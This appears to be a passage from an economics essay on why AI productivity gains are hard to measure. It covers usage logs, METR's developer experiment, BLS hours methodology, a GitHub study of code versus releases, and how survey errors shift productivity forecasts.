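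Workers whose main AI tool came from their employer used AI more often and reported larger gains than other users. The AI use that employers don't know about is therefore probably lighter than the use they know about, and employers probably miss a smaller share of the time saved than of the users.

### Usage logs

An employer's logs miss queries from personal accounts and include those sent only to meet a usage target, so the total can be too low or too high. Suppose staff send 1,000 useful queries a week, 300 of them from personal accounts, and another 300 pointless ones from company accounts to meet a target. The company logs 1,000 queries, which happens to equal the number of useful ones. If the employer then drops the target, the logged total falls to 700 and managers may think interest in AI is fading, although the number of useful queries hasn't changed.

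At the Chinese medical-device company, 31 percent of queries were repeated or off-task under the higher quota. Token counts are at least as easy to inflate. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Amazon dropped its token leaderboard and that Uber used up its AI budget in four months.

Payment records don't depend on what workers say or what managers know. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that 46.6 percent of businesses use AI, based on what they spend. But these records include unused subscriptions and omit free accounts, even heavily used ones. The businesses whose spending Ramp can see may also differ from the average firm, so Ramp's rate isn't directly comparable with the Census Bureau's.

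### Experiments and the people who won't take part

Timed experiments need people who are willing to work without AI, and such people have become harder to find.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in the second round of its study of programmers. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, who listed their planned tasks before METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had left some tasks off the list for the same reason. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

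Leaving out a few tasks on which AI saves a lot of time can greatly change an experiment's result. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 percent of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and about 18 with it, a saving of 52 percent. If the developer leaves out the long task, the measured saving is 10 percent.

However, this developer might never have done the 20-hour task by hand. In that case, AI made a two-hour task worth doing rather than saving 18 hours, and the benefit depends on how useful the result is. METR similarly notes that some developers now choose different kinds of work because they have AI.

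Other problems made the measurements less reliable. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have led some people to refuse to take part. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" about how much the speedup has grown.

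Fifty-seven developers took part when METR repeated its study, so The Next Web overstates the case in saying that METR could not repeat it because developers refused to take part. These developers told METR why they were withholding tasks, so they weren't concealing anything. But the largest savings are the most likely to be missing from the data, as they would be if the heaviest users were concealing their gains.

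Secret AI use during an experiment would lead researchers to underestimate how much time AI saves. If AI cuts a 100-minute task to 80 minutes, but people secretly use it on a quarter of the tasks they are supposed to do without it, those tasks will take an average of 95 minutes. The researchers will then find a saving of about 16 percent instead of 20.

Experiments can also overstate how much AI raises productivity in ordinary jobs. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to use it well, while many workers get no such help.

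METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also randomly assign each developer to work with or without AI for the whole study. That would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### How the United States counts hours

Since November 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has started from the hours that employers pay all their employees for, instead of building the total mainly from the hours of production and nonsupervisory staff. BLS's *A New Methodology for Estimating Hours Worked for U.S. Labor Productivity Measurement* explains how the agency then removes paid leave and adds unpaid work:

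hours worked = hours paid × (1 − L) × (1 + U),

where L is paid leave as a share of hours paid, and U is off-the-clock work as a share of the paid hours that people actually worked. Employers supply the figures for leave. The figures for off-the-clock work come from a monthly household survey that asks people how many hours they worked.

BLS tells employers to report salaried staff at their standard workweek, so slack during the day counts as hours worked. But time saved on unpaid evening work can raise measured productivity, because the household survey can pick up the drop in hours. Suppose a manager is paid for 40 hours a week but works 45, and AI lets them do the same work in 41. If the manager reports the change, measured output per hour rises by almost 10 percent, although the firm's output and the manager's salary stay the same. If the manager keeps reporting 45 hours, out of habit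 or to look hardworking, the gain doesn't appear in the data. Workers can therefore distort official productivity figures through the hours they report, even if no one asks them about AI.

According to BLS, studies that compared the household survey with time diaries found that people report their hours accurately on average, but that more educated workers overstate their hours and less educated workers understate them. Overstating by the same two hours every year doesn't distort measured productivity growth, but working fewer hours without reporting the change does. Educated workers have the most time savings from AI that could go unreported.

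The headline figure also leaves out some real gains. BLS's *Productivity Measures* explains that business output excludes general government and nonprofit institutions. If AI lets a nonprofit hospital treat more patients with the same staff, the U.S. business productivity figure doesn't change.

### When more code doesn't become more software

Even if every worker is honest and nobody slacks off, a large gain in one task can produce a small gain in final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's records of AI use, so they didn't have to ask anyone how much AI had helped.

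The study covers three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. After developers had adopted all three, their monthly work compared with what it would otherwise have been as follows:

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
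| Commits (sets of code changes saved together) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. An employer who saw these numbers might instead suspect developers of keeping five-sixths of the gain as slack.

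They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number describes how easily more of one can replace the other, and 0.25 means that it is hard. As a simplified illustration, suppose that finished software Y depends equally on the amount of code C and the amount of human review R, each set to 1 before AI. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

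Y = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × R⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code rises to 2.8 and review stays at 1, finished software rises by 24 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent. To gain much more, the firm would have to speed up review.

Developers in the comparison group who used AI without the researchers' knowledge could also have distorted this study by making the tools look less effective than they are. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each new user with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had AI. They also chose comparison developers who were equally active beforehand, since people may start using a tool when they are about to get busy. This matching is less reliable than random assignment, but the two groups' activity showed no sign of diverging before the new users adopted the tools.

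Customers may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps rose on the Apple and Google app stores and Chrome's extension store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and its indirect measures of quality may miss improvements in releases.

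### What the errors do to forecasts

A simple way to forecast AI's effect on productivity is to multiply the share of workers who use AI by the time each of them saves, then convert the result into a productivity gain. Bick, Blandin and Deming used this method in 2025. They estimated that AI saved 1.4 percent of all work hours in late 2024, and used an economic model to convert this into a potential productivity gain of 1.1 percent.

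The FRED Blog gives newer inputs. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, and AI saved 2.2 percent of all hours, so each user saved about 5.6 percent of theirs. If the relationship between hours and productivity is the same as in the 2025 estimate, the potential gain is now about 1.7 percent. The table shows how errors in the survey answers would change both estimates:

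| What is true | Gain with late 2024 inputs | Gain with mid-2026 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The survey answers are accurate | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| The survey's adoption rate is a third too low | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Users overstate the time saved by half | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Both errors occur | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The two errors cancel out exactly, because correcting an adoption rate that is a third too low raises the estimate by half, and correcting savings overstated by half lowers it by a third. If only one error occurs, the corrected 2026 estimate could be as low as 1.2 percent or as high as 2.6 percent.

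The gain is 2.6 percent if workers who hide their AI use save as much time as those who are open about it. They could save twice as much, since people with large savings have the most to hide, and the gain would then be about 3.5 percent.

These are estimates of what AI could add if workers used all the saved time productively. Measured productivity rises by less when workers take some of that time as leisure. In the Korean survey, leisure at work accounted for roughly 40 percent of the time saved. If the same were true in the United States, the 1.7 percent would fall to about 1.0 percent until employers reclaimed that time. A forecaster who is right about the technology can therefore still be wrong about productivity growth over the next few years.

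### Which data are hardest to distort

Records of finished work that customers pay for or use are the hardest for workers to distort. A developer can easily claim to save ten hours a week or inflate a count of queries or lines of code, but can't easily make thousands of people use an app. These records are most informative when researchers randomly choose whole teams or firms to get AI, because nobody then has to volunteer to do particular tasks without it. Researchers would still have to check whether the teams or firms not given AI were secretly using it.

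Official statistics are also hard to distort with false claims about AI, and they cover most of the economy. But they can't show how much growth is due to AI.

Confidential surveys of workers are the best evidence of time that workers save and keep, despite their errors, because employers can't report slack they don't know about and logs record only the use of a tool. Surveys are more useful when researchers can compare them with output. If the workers in the illustration report saving 5 percent of their hours while output stays flat, they may be keeping the saved time for themselves, exaggerating or waiting for a slower colleague later in the process. A temporary bonus for extra output, paid to everyone involved in the work, could help separate these explanations. Workers with real slack could produce 5.6 percent more within their paid 40 hours, while workers who had exaggerated would need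 extra time.
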